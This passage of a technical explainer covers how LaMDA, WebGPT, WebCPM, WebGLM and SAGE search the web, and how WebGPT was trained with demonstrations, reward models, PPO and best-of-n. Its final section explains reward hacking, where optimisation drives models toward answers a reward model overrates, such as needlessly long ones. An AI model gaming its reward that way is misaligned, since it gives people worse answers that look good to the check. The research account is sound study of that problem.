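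Gao and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because Google had not trained LaMDA to preserve drafts. For PaLM's texts, they also had to invent a user who had asked to hear something interesting. The last row needed no invented user because it uses LaMDA's own conversational replies, yet LaMDA preserved the intent least often there. Swapping one interesting fact for another may do no harm in a chat, but it is a more serious problem when the user has asked for something specific, as in the Gascoigne conversation.

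The same experiments also exposed risks for other systems that search after drafting:

- **The draft can bias the search.** One draft contained the claim that California produces the most peaches. When Gao and colleagues used the sentence itself as the query, they found an article that agreed with it. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article that named South Carolina. Whichever article was right, the first query had turned up only agreement.
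- **Checking can spoil a correct draft.** A draft correctly placed the 1980s television series *In the Heat of the Night* on NBC. RARR found a page about watching it on MeTV, a channel that showed repeats, and changed the network to MeTV.
- **A correction may not reach the conclusion.** RARR changed a statement that Homer Simpson has five fingers to four, but left the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five.

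LaMDA writes many of its queries as a few keywords, such as "Rafael Nadal's age", which don't presuppose an answer. It also rewrites the whole reply, so it could correct a conclusion along with the premise behind it. Gao and colleagues did not test whether LaMDA reliably avoids presupposing answers or corrects such conclusions.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared models that cite while they write with models that add citations to a finished draft. Most of their tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Two annotators found that the sources supported every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards, and in 69% of those with citations written along with the text. The study is about when a system attaches citations, not when it searches, and it averages over quite different methods. Access to retrieved text often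 made a much bigger difference than the timing. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims, adding retrieved text raised the citation score of models that cite while writing from 27% to 77%.

The choice of order also affects how much training and processing a system needs. *C²-Cite* (2026) points out that adding sources after the draft works without fine-tuning the model for the task, but requires a second stage of processing. LaMDA needs both the fine-tuning and the extra processing, which runs the model at least once more for each query.

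### Where the check fails

Thoppilan and colleagues published several conversations in which LaMDA gave false answers despite its access to the toolset. The transcripts omit the drafts and queries, so a reader can't tell whether the model failed to search, searched badly or misused what it found.

In a conversation about the British fashion designer Alexander McQueen, the fine-tuned LaMDA asked whether the user had seen *The Queen*, a film about Elizabeth II, and claimed that his designs were on display throughout. The reply contained no citation, and the similar names may have led the model to connect McQueen with the film. Before fine-tuning, the model had instead falsely claimed in the same conversation that McQueen was murdered.

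Another user tested LaMDA's arithmetic. LaMDA correctly added 1,736,271 and 284,617,183. The user then asked how many apples would remain from 184,624 after giving 18,371 to Ben, and LaMDA answered 164,292. When the user repeated the question without Ben's name, LaMDA answered 6 and cited a page on Brainly, a homework-help site. No page about another sum could support either reply. The correct answer is 166,253, so both replies were wrong, although Thoppilan and colleagues mention only one miss in this conversation.

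The calculator could have done the subtraction if the model had sent it "184624-18371". The addition question was already written as arithmetic, but the model first had to turn the question about apples into arithmetic. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that they made progress only on simple questions of fact and that more complex reasoning remained an open problem.

Another gap is that the workers' rules require no check of statements about the persona's own habits, which a user could easily take as advice. For example, when asked how long pickles take to ferment, LaMDA replied that it fermented them for "a few days to a few hours" and linked to a recipe.

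In the last example, a user asked when Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon. LaMDA replied that he was the first human in space but that there was no evidence he had landed on the moon, and it cited a history website. The user repeated the question, and LaMDA again rejected the premise. The user then asked why anyone would go to space without visiting the moon, and LaMDA suggested that people could collect things there. When the user asked what Gagarin had collected, LaMDA replied, without a citation, that he had brought back rock samples from the moon.

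## How WebGPT learned to browse from human demonstrations

LaMDA works only from what its toolset returns, while WebGPT can also open a page, scroll through it, follow links and save passages for its answer. OpenAI trained it on demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing the whole task, from the first search to the finished answer with references.

### A browser made of text

OpenAI wrote a browser for WebGPT. It fetches each web page, reduces it to plain text and numbers the links. At every step, the model receives a written summary of the current state and replies with one command.

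| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search, with a query | Sends the query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click, with a link number | Opens that link |
| Find in page, with some text | Jumps to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote, with some text | Saves the text as a reference |
| Scroll up or down, by 1, 2 or 3 | Moves through the page |
| Top | Returns to the top of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
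| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the answering phase |
| End: Nonsense or Controversial | Stops without an answer |

If the model writes anything else, nothing happens, but the attempt still uses up one of its actions.

Each step starts with a fresh context, so the summary is the model's only memory of earlier steps. It contains the question, the quotes saved so far, a list of past actions, the title and visible text of the current page, and the number of actions left. This keeps the input fairly short no matter how many pages the model opens, but the model loses any passage it scrolls past without quoting.

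The browser saves a quote only if the text appears on the current page, so the model can't invent a quotation. To quote a long passage, the model can write just the opening and closing words.

Browsing stops when the model gives an end command, reaches the maximum number of actions (100 in OpenAI's tests) or reaches the limit on the total length of its quotes. If it has saved at least one quote and has not chosen to skip the answer, it then writes one. For this phase it receives only the question and the numbered quotes, each with its page title and domain name. It can no longer check the context of a quote, and it may add a claim that none of the quotes supports, because it can still use knowledge stored in its parameters.

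### One question in the browser

Nakano and colleagues illustrate the browser with the question "How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts?" Four commands come before the state that they show:

1. Search for "how to train crows to bring you gifts".
2. Click on "Gifts From Crows", a page on a website about birds.
3. Quote a sentence from the page, which states that crows and their relatives are the only animals known to give gifts to humans.
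4. Go back to the search results.

At the fifth step, the summary shows the question, the quoted sentence, these four actions and the search results, with 96 actions left. It no longer includes the rest of the page about gifts. The results also include a page called "How to Make Friends With Crows".

The saved sentence doesn't explain how to train a crow, so a sensible next step would be to open that second page and quote some advice. If the model ended browsing now, it would have to answer from the question and a single sentence about gifts, and any advice on training crows would come from its parameters.

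### Keeping existing answers out of reach

Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset taken from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One question asks why we decided that certain words were "bad". Such questions are good practice for a browsing model because the answer takes a paragraph and may draw on several sources. But Reddit users had already answered them, so a model could find the original thread and copy an answer.

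To prevent this, Nakano and colleagues removed all search results and links that led to Reddit or to Quora, another question-and-answer site. They also blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question, or with the reference answer if the dataset supplied one. The browser showed an error message for blocked pages. This should stop the model from using a website that has copied the whole thread, but a page that paraphrases the best answer would not be blocked. A question of fewer than ten words can't trigger the check by itself.

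Qin, Cai and colleagues (2023) had a similar problem when building *WebCPM*, a Chinese counterpart to WebGPT. When they looked up questions from the Chinese forums Zhihu and Baidu Zhidao, they often found well-organised answers on several websites, even after blocking both forums. They therefore had annotators write new questions in Chinese, using Reddit questions as a guide.

### Recording people at work

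GPT-3 could already read a passage and write a coherent answer, but it could not use the browser's commands. OpenAI therefore collected 6,209 human demonstrations, 5,711 of them on ELI5 questions. The other 498 covered trivia, school science, questions written by people trying out the model, and requests to check the facts in another model's answers. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes on average, or roughly 1,550 hours in total.

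The contractors used a graphical version of the browser, with essentially the same information and actions as the model's version. It left out the list of past actions, which people could remember, and let them scroll only one step at a time, as people normally do. OpenAI then merged consecutive scrolls, so three scrolls down became a single command to scroll down by 3.

Qin and colleagues object to merging scrolls in this way. Someone who scrolls three times has looked at each part of the page and found nothing useful. The merged record leaves out the parts in between, so the model has to predict a jump of three scrolls without seeing the text that led the person to keep going.

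Fifty-six contractors supplied the project's demonstrations and comparisons. OpenAI hired 10 of them through the freelance platform Upwork and 46 through the data company Surge AI. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. They watched a video, read detailed instructions and completed a paid trial of a few hours. OpenAI paid them by the hour. In surveys, the great majority said they enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, though a sizeable minority found the tasks repetitive.

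Five contractors provided about half of WebGPT's data. If the demonstrations were similarly concentrated, WebGPT learned much of how to search from a few people.

### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is supervised training that makes a model reproduce the actions in demonstrations. Each step of a recording becomes a training example. The input is the summary s at that step, and the target is the command a that the person gave. Training minimises

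−Σ log p(a | s),

where the sum runs over the recorded steps. This is the same kind of objective as in pre-training, applied to commands. In the crow example, the first input contains the question and an empty browser, and the target is the search for "how to train crows to bring you gifts". At the last step, the input is the question with its quotes, and the target is the person's written answer.

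Training treats every recorded step as correct, including the poor ones. One contractor, answering the question about "bad" words, repeated Dictionary.com's claim that a racist comparison dates back "hundreds of centuries". This is almost certainly false, since it would mean more than 10,000 years, and the page presumably meant hundreds of years. A model trained on this answer learns to write similar ones.

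Nakano and colleagues applied behaviour cloning to GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They held back about 4% of the demonstrations to test how well each model predicted commands it had not trained on. They kept training past the point where these predictions were most accurate. The models' answers usually kept improving for a while after that point, according to a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to score answers. The 175-billion-parameter model went through the demonstrations three times.

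To find out how much more demonstrations would help, they trained models on different fractions of the data and scored the results with a reward model. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the score by about 0.13. A difference of d points on this scale means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

A one-point advantage corresponds to a preference rate of 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. An advantage of 0.13 corresponds to 1/(1 + e^(−0.13)), or about 53%. People would choose the answer from the model with twice the demonstrations about 53 times out of 100, where 50 would mean no difference.

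That is a small gain for another 1,550 hours of work. If the trend continued, reaching a 73% preference would take between seven and eight further doublings, or about 1.3 million demonstrations. Doubling the number of parameters produced an even smaller gain, roughly 0.09 points. These figures are a reward model's predictions, although Nakano and colleagues found that such predictions matched human preferences well for models not trained with reinforcement learning.

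### Why copying should not beat the original

A model that imitated the demonstrators perfectly would give answers as good as theirs, so judges comparing the two would prefer the model's answer half the time, counting ties as half a win. Behaviour cloning does not measure answer quality, so it does not train the model to outperform the people it copies.

WebGPT's best version generated 64 answers to each question and used a reward model to choose one. Judges preferred the chosen answers to those written by the demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues took this result as a sign that human feedback was essential, and OpenAI also credited feedback when it announced the system.

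They cautioned, however, that a model trained only on demonstrations could still exceed 50% if it behaved less noisily than the people. Suppose a task has ten steps and demonstrators make the sensible choice 90% of the time at each, and otherwise a poor one. All ten choices are sensible in only 35% of the recordings. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, makes the model favour its more probable outputs. At 0.8, the value used in OpenAI's tests, a 90% choice becomes a 94% choice, and the model makes all ten choices sensibly about 54% of the time. This works only if the demonstrators' mistakes are scattered. If most of them make the same mistake, the model will make it more often than they do.

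WebGPT's own results suggest that the effect was not large enough. Judges preferred the best version to the same model without the selection step 68% of the time, a lead of 0.75 points on the reward scale. They preferred it to the demonstrators 56% of the time, a lead of 0.24 points. The model trained by imitation alone would therefore be about 0.51 points behind the demonstrators, and judges would prefer its answers to theirs only about 37% of the time. This estimate is rough because it assumes that results from separate comparisons add up on one scale.

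### Correcting a draft or doing the whole task

Unlike LaMDA's crowdworkers, who corrected the model's drafts, WebGPT's contractors started with only a question. They decided what to search for, which pages to open, what to quote and when to stop, and then wrote the answer themselves.

A full demonstration can teach skills that a correction to a draft cannot, such as leaving an unhelpful page or collecting evidence from several sites before writing, but it takes a lot of work. For LaMDA, Google's workers annotated more than six turns of conversation for every demonstration collected for WebGPT, although a turn is much smaller than a whole research task.

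LaMDA's data include the model's own mistakes, which is an advantage over WebGPT's demonstrations. The demonstrations record only human choices, so WebGPT has few examples of how to recover after making an odd search or opening a useless page that no contractor would have chosen.

### Open versions of the browser

OpenAI released 19,578 of its comparisons but not the demonstrations. Qin and colleagues made a public counterpart, WebCPM, by recording 23 annotators as they answered questions in Chinese. They paid the annotators per question instead of by the hour. The dataset contains 5,500 questions and 125,954 actions, or 22.9 per question. An average recording includes 2.5 searches and 3.3 opened pages, so most of the work was reading and quoting. Eight inspectors checked the recordings, and the checks on searches and quotes removed about a quarter of the recordings.

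Qin and colleagues changed several of WebGPT's commands. They dropped "find in page" because annotators rarely used it, which would have left the model with too few examples to learn from. They recorded each scroll separately. They also added a command that joins two quotes, for passages that extend beyond the visible text. This command made up 5.4% of all actions.

They divided the work among separate models, which choose the next action, write queries, extract quotes and compose the answer. The best action model, with 10 billion parameters, chose the same action as the annotator in about 60% of steps. The other 40% were not necessarily mistakes, since several actions may be reasonable at a given point. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the list of past actions from the input lowered the score from 58.9 to 53.4, which shows that a written record of earlier steps, which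 WebGPT also relies on, helps the model choose its next action.

WebCPM used no human feedback beyond the recordings, so it also shows how well a model can perform by imitation alone. Judges compared answers written from three sources of material with the annotators' own answers.

| Who found the material | Model's answer preferred | Equally good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, by browsing | 19.0% | 13.5% | 32.5% |
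| The annotators | 16.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| A single search, with passages ranked by shared words | 7.5% | 18.0% | 25.5% |

Browsing was better than a single search, but the model still found worse material than the annotators did. Even with the annotators' material, its answers lost more than half of the comparisons, so its writing was a weakness too.

In *WebGLM*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2023) eliminated browsing. Their system sends the question to Google once, downloads the top pages in parallel and splits them into paragraphs. A small retriever picks the five most relevant, and a 10-billion-parameter model writes the answer from them.

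WebGLM needs no recordings of people browsing. A version of GPT-3, given one example in its input, wrote 83,000 answers with citations to serve as training data. A program then compared the wording of each answer with its sources and discarded answers that shared little wording with them, cited too few of them or often cited the wrong one. This left 45,000 answers. Because the filter measures shared words, it could keep a false answer that closely follows a bad source. Liu and colleagues also replaced paid judges with online forum users' votes on answers.

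The WebGLM paper mainly criticizes WebGPT for being slow. It calculates from WebGPT's published answers that the largest version made an average of 3.82 searches and opened 6.96 pages per question. It estimates that this took about 52 seconds, including 29 seconds to generate the commands. WebGLM collects its material in about 5 seconds.

Evaluators ranked the systems' answers to 200 questions from OpenAI's demonstration website alongside answers written by people. WebGLM beat the human answer 43% of the time, the largest WebGPT 45% and the 13-billion-parameter WebGPT 18%. WebGPT's browsing found better sources, with the largest version scoring 2.51 out of 3 for relevance against 1.98 for WebGLM. But better sources improved the answers only slightly. WebGLM's writing model scored 2.88 out of 3 for correctness with the passages WebGPT had found, compared with 2.76 with the paragraphs from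 WebGLM's single search and 1.98 with no sources.

So one search brought most of the benefit for these questions. Questions that require finding one fact before searching for the next are harder to answer with a single search, and systems from 2025 and 2026 focus on them.

### Training without human recordings

Human recordings are even more expensive to collect for longer searches. *SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls the cost of collecting them prohibitive and generates training data with language models instead. It mentions WebDancer and WebShaper, two systems from 2025, as similar efforts.

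SAGE produces questions with known answers, without any browsing records to imitate. A search agent then learns by trial and error to reach the answers, so it has to work out its own sequence of searches. The difficult part is to make questions that are both correct and hard enough:

1. A model receives a random Wikipedia article and a target number of searches, from three to seven. It searches for related material and writes a question and an answer.
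2. A search agent tries to answer the question four times. The pair counts as correct if at least one attempt reaches the same answer. It counts as hard enough if the shortest successful attempt needed at least the target number of searches.
3. If the pair fails either test, the first model receives the records of all the attempts and writes a new version, up to three times.

At first, only 18% of the pairs passed both tests, often because the search agent needed only one search where the question writer had expected two. After three rounds of feedback, 50% passed. Most of this improvement came from trying again, since 47% passed when the model started over each time without seeing the records.

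Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on these questions and tested it on FRAMES, a set of difficult questions written by people. It answered 32.3% correctly, compared with 26.2% for the same model trained on two large public datasets. On another test, MuSiQue, it scored 22.3%, barely more than the 21.6% scored by a model trained on MuSiQue's own questions.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both writes and checks SAGE's questions. If it misreads an article the same way both times, a wrong answer will pass as correct. The method also depends on questions with known answers, so that a program or another model can check responses against them. Most ELI5 questions have no single right answer, so developers still need people to judge which explanation is better.

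## How WebGPT was trained on human preferences

Behaviour cloning teaches a model to act as the demonstrators did, whether or not their answers were good. OpenAI therefore also collected comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and judges which is better. It trained a reward model to predict these judgements. OpenAI could then use the reward model's scores to train WebGPT further by reinforcement learning, or to pick the best of several finished answers.

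### How a rater compares two answers

The contractors worked in an interface that showed a question and two answers, each with its own references. Models had written most of the answers. The full procedure had seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or nobody should answer it.
2. Read answer A and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy the sources are that the answer relies on.
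4. Go through the answer's claims, marking how well each is supported and whether it is relevant to the question.
5. Do the same for answer B.
6. Compare the answers on separate points, such as the amount of unsupported information and the coherence of the text.
7. Give an overall verdict on which answer is more useful.

For each rating in the last two steps, the contractor chose one of five options, from "A much better" through "equally good" to "B much better".

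Nakano and colleagues asked contractors to judge only whether claims were supported, not to research whether they were true. Suppose a rater compares two published answers to the question about "bad" words, one by WebGPT and one by a demonstrator. WebGPT's answer relies on a Vermont Public Radio programme with a cognitive scientist, and the quoted passage supports the claim that each word has a different history. The demonstrator's answer contains the "hundreds of centuries" error, which also appears in its quotation from Dictionary.com. A rater who trusts the dictionary could mark that claim as supported and would be following the instructions.

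Contractors used their own judgement for the overall verdict, guided by a rough order of priorities. Unsupported information mattered most, followed by whether the answer addressed the core question. Additional helpful information came next, then coherence and citation errors, and finally irrelevant material. A lively answer with an invented detail should therefore usually lose to a duller one whose claims are all supported.

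OpenAI collected 21,548 comparisons, all but 480 of them on ELI5 questions. Each took about 10 minutes on average, or roughly 3,600 hours in total, more than twice the time spent on demonstrations. Two contractors who judged the same pair agreed 73% of the time. The researchers did about 100 of the tasks themselves, and contractors agreed with them 74% of the time. Both figures count it as half an agreement when one person preferred an answer and the other rated the two equally good. People choosing at random would agree about half the time, so the judgments were informative but very noisy.

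Nakano and colleagues used only the overall verdict from each comparison for training. They merged "much better" with "better", so each ten-minute comparison produced one of three labels: A, B or a tie. For most of the project, contractors could skip everything except the verdict in 90% of tasks. The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. Verdicts alone give a reward model no direct information about which claim lacked support or which source a rater distrusted.

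### Turning verdicts into a score

The reward model takes a question and an answer with its references, and outputs a single score, r. To build the reward model, OpenAI took the behaviour-cloned model, removed its final layer, which produces token probabilities, and trained the rest to output this score.

A verdict records only which answer won, so the training procedure needs a rule that connects scores to preferences. It assumes that the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other. If P is the probability that a rater prefers A to B, then

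r_A − r_B = log(P / (1 − P)).

Solving for P gives

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the logistic function. A one-point gap means odds of e to 1, which is the 73% preference rate mentioned earlier. (That this equals the agreement rate between raters is a coincidence.) A gap of two points means 88%. Only the difference matters. Adding five points to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a high score means that an answer is better than the alternatives and doesn't show that it is good.

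Training minimises the cross-entropy loss,

L = −[y · log P + (1 − y) · log(1 − P)],

where y is 1 if the rater preferred A, 0 if the rater preferred B, and 1/2 for a tie. The loss pushes the gap r_A − r_B up or down with a force of y − P. Suppose the reward model currently puts A one point ahead, so that P = 0.73:

| Rater's verdict | y | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 1 | 0.31 | +0.27 |
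| Equally good | 1/2 | 0.81 | −0.23 |
| B is better | 0 | 1.31 | −0.73 |

The scores change most when the human judgment contradicts the model's prediction. A tie moves the two scores closer together, because the loss for a tie is lowest when they are equal.

OpenAI trained the final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling its number of parameters raised it by only about 0.4%. Disagreement between raters limits this accuracy. If each rater sides with the majority view with probability q, two raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 73% when q is about 0.84. Leaving ties aside, even a perfect predictor of the majority view would therefore match an individual rater's judgment at most about 84% of the time.

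### Reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, each WebGPT attempt, or episode, runs from the first search to the finished answer, which the reward model then scores. Unlike behaviour cloning, this gives the model practice with its own odd searches and the useless pages it finds.

The total reward for an episode is

reward = r(question, answer) − 0.02 · Σ log(π(token) / π_BC(token)).

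Here π(token) is the probability that the current model gave to a token it wrote, π_BC(token) is the probability that the behaviour-cloned model, from which this training started, would have given to the same token, and the sum runs over every token in the episode. The reward model's score is added only at the end of the episode, while the other term, the KL penalty, applies at each token. If the behaviour-cloned model gave a token a probability of 10% and the current model gives it 40%, the logarithm of the ratio is 1.39 and the penalty is 0.028 points. Averaged over the current model's episodes, the sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the behaviour-cloned model, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). OpenAI added the penalty because a reward model may be badly wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on.

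The algorithm that makes the updates is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). "Policy" is the term for the model's probabilities of taking each possible action. PPO works in rounds:

1. The current model attempts a batch of questions.
2. A second network, trained alongside the model, predicts at each token how much reward to expect. The advantage, A, measures how much better things turned out than predicted.
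3. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.

A large update is risky because the advantages describe attempts by the old version of the model. PPO therefore maximises, for each token,

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" replaces any value outside the given range with the nearest limit. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, clipping removes the incentive to move ρ outside that range. For WebGPT, ε was 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 30%, raising it beyond 36% in that round brings no further gain. Clipping thus limits the change in each round, while the KL penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point over many rounds.

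These rounds took several hours each because browsing is slow. To get more out of each browsing episode, Nakano and colleagues had the model write 15 more answers from the same quotes, each scored as an extra, answer-only episode. They tried this because answering accounted for slightly more of the variation in scores than browsing did, despite taking far fewer steps. The change made training about twice as sample-efficient.

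Ninety per cent of the training questions came from ELI5 and the rest from TriviaQA. OpenAI used none of these questions to collect demonstrations or train the reward model. It varied the limit on browsing actions at random between 20 and 100.

Nakano and colleagues stopped training the 175-billion-parameter model after 18 rounds, when it was about 12 nats from the starting model. At 0.02 points per nat, the KL penalty was then only about 0.24 points. The choice of when to stop also helped limit how far the model moved from its starting point, and they used it to some extent instead of tuning the penalty.

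### Best-of-n

Best-of-n uses the reward model without any further training. The model attempts the same question n times, with a new browsing session each time, and the system returns the answer that the reward model scores highest. OpenAI tested n values of 4, 16 and 64.

Answering a question with n attempts takes n times the computation of a single attempt. For a given amount of computation, Nakano and colleagues found a moderate amount of repeated sampling efficient, because the same computation could also run a larger model. In their main evaluations, they used 4 attempts for the 760-million-parameter model, 16 for the 13-billion one and 64 for the 175-billion one.

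To choose n, they needed to know how good the selected answer would be at each value. Sampling n new answers for every measurement and keeping the top-scoring one would take 64 answers each time at n = 64, so their estimator reuses the same N answers. It ranks them by the reward model's score, from S_1 (lowest) to S_N (highest), and averages the quality of each group's top-scoring answer over every possible group of n.

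Answer S_i wins a group if the other n − 1 members all rank below it. There are i − 1 answers below it, so this happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible groups, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate is therefore

Σ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] · R_val(S_i),

with i running from n to N. R_val is the score from a separate "validation" reward model, which OpenAI trained on different comparisons. If one reward model both picked the answers and graded them, an error that helped an answer win would also inflate its grade.

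With N = 4 and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The lowest-ranked answer never wins, the next wins one pair, the next two and the highest three, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Suppose the validation scores, in the same order, are 0.2, 0.5, 1.1 and 0.8. The estimate for best-of-2 is then (0.5 + 2 × 1.1 + 3 × 0.8) / 6 = 0.85. The same four answers also give estimates for the other values of n:

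| n | Weights, from lowest to highest rank | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.80 |

In this invented example, the answer that the reward model scores highest gets only the second-highest score from the validation model. More attempts make that answer more likely to be selected, so the estimate rises and then falls.

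For WebGPT, the estimates matched human preferences well up to n = 64. Nakano and colleagues expected them to become too high at much larger values of n, because the validation model is also imperfect.

### What each method added

Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the behaviour-cloned model's 68% of the time, a lead of about 0.75 points. They preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers to the behaviour-cloned model's only 58% of the time, a lead of about 0.32 points. When OpenAI applied best-of-n to the reinforcement-learning model, the results were hardly better than with best-of-n alone.

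OpenAI therefore left reinforcement learning out of the final WebGPT and trained the model only on demonstrations. Human preferences influenced its answers only through the reward model, which chose among 64 attempts. Raters preferred the chosen answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the top Reddit answers 69% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues also carefully tuned the behaviour cloning baseline, adjusting its sampling temperature and the number of training passes over the demonstrations. This alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning. Without this tuning, reinforcement learning would have looked more useful than it was.

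A win rate of 68% is also far below what best-of-64 achieves when answers are compared by reward model score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the selected answer scores higher than a fresh answer from the same model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This is because each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh answer comes out on top with probability 1/(n + 1). For n = 64, the limit is 98.5%. Part of the gap between this and 68% comes from noise in human judgments, since raters often disagree. The rest comes from the reward model giving higher scores to answers that people don't prefer.

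### Why reinforcement learning gained less

Although both methods used the same reward model, their results differed. Nakano and colleagues suggested four possible reasons but did not test them separately.

Sixty-four attempts use far more computation per question than one, which may itself be an advantage. The combined experiment fits this idea, because the reinforcement-learning model was no longer behind once it also had many attempts. But it wasn't clearly ahead either, so it had lost its earlier advantage over behaviour cloning. Nakano and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied, which leaves best-of-n with less to choose from.

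Best-of-n doesn't always outperform reinforcement learning, however. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared the two methods on ordinary written instructions, without browsing, and used a large reward model in place of human raters. Reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher score from this model than best-of-n did. Something about WebGPT's task or training must therefore have contributed to the opposite result.

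One possible explanation for the gain is that the model can't predict which searches will turn up something useful. With 64 attempts, it can visit many more sites, and the reward model scores the answers afterwards. At about seven opened pages per answer, 64 attempts might open some 450 pages, with many repeats. However, answering accounted for slightly more of the variation in reward than browsing, so much of the gain may come from choosing between different write-ups of similar material. Generating all 64 answers from a single set of quotes would test this, but Nakano and colleagues did not report that comparison.

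An explanation based on the reward model's training data has better evidence. Most of the comparisons involved answers from behaviour-cloned and best-of-n models, so the training data included few answers like those that reinforcement learning produces. Reinforcement learning could therefore have produced answers on which reward models trained on such data are unreliable. This may be why Nakano and colleagues vouched for a reward model's predictions only where they had not used reinforcement learning.

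The effect of tuning is harder to assess. Reinforcement learning has many more settings to tune than best-of-n, which has little beyond the number of attempts. Human evaluations were noisy and expensive, so OpenAI used them to compare only a couple of stopping points for the largest model. Better settings might well have taken reinforcement learning beyond 58%, given how much the baseline gained from tuning.

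### Distance from the starting model

Reinforcement learning moved the largest model about 12 nats from its starting point. Best-of-n does not change the model's parameters, but the answers it returns follow a different distribution from single answers, and one can calculate the distance between the two distributions.

Give every possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, according to the reward model. The rank of a single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so its probability density is 1. The highest of n ranks has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the ratio between these densities, taken over the selected answers:

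KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u].

For the highest of n ranks, the average of log u is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats.

The calculation assumes that the n answers are all different. Beirami and colleagues showed that, in general, the formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. If a model can produce only two answers, one better than the other, with equal probability, best-of-64 almost always returns the better one, and the true divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is much less than 1, because the model is very unlikely to produce the same answer twice. A WebGPT episode consists of a series of browser commands and a paragraph of text, so any particular episode should be extremely improbable, and 3.2 nats should be close to the true divergence.

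Reinforcement learning thus moved the model almost four times as far as best-of-64 did, for less than half the gain in points. Covering 12 nats with best-of-n would take about 440,000 attempts per question. In OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022), Hilton and Gao calculate that 10 nats would take about 60,000, and that is roughly how far reinforcement learning could typically go in tasks such as summarising before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n is therefore only practical for fairly small distances.

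These distances do not show that reinforcement learning optimised the reward four times as hard. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by distance, because a model can change a lot without any effect on the reward. For example, if WebGPT started writing "photo" instead of "picture" in its queries, every such query would add to the divergence, but the answers might be no better or worse. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the reward model's score instead of against the divergence, the two methods looked much more alike.

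### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model is only a substitute for human judgement, and the answers can get worse if training pushes its score high enough. This problem, called over-optimisation or reward hacking, is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

OpenAI had run into this before WebGPT, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), whose method WebGPT follows. Researchers trained several versions of a model, each optimised to a different degree against the same reward model, and had people compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

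Selecting answers by their score explains part of this. Suppose the score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, both normally distributed and equally variable. An answer that scores two points above average will then be only one point better than average in expectation, because half of its lead comes from the error. Under these assumptions, choosing a higher-scoring answer still improves quality on average, but by less than the difference in scores.

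Quality falls only if the reward model is systematically wrong about unusual answers. For example, Gao and colleagues note that if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They had seen this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains more generally that a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail, because optimisation concentrates on the answers the model overrates most.

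Measuring the decline with people would have required a huge number of verdicts, so Gao and colleagues simulated them. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the human raters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised against them, and checked the results with the gold model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed

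best-of-n: R = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its data. For best-of-n, R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times as many nats. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so R began to decline later. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues say in a footnote that their results with WebGPT looked similar.

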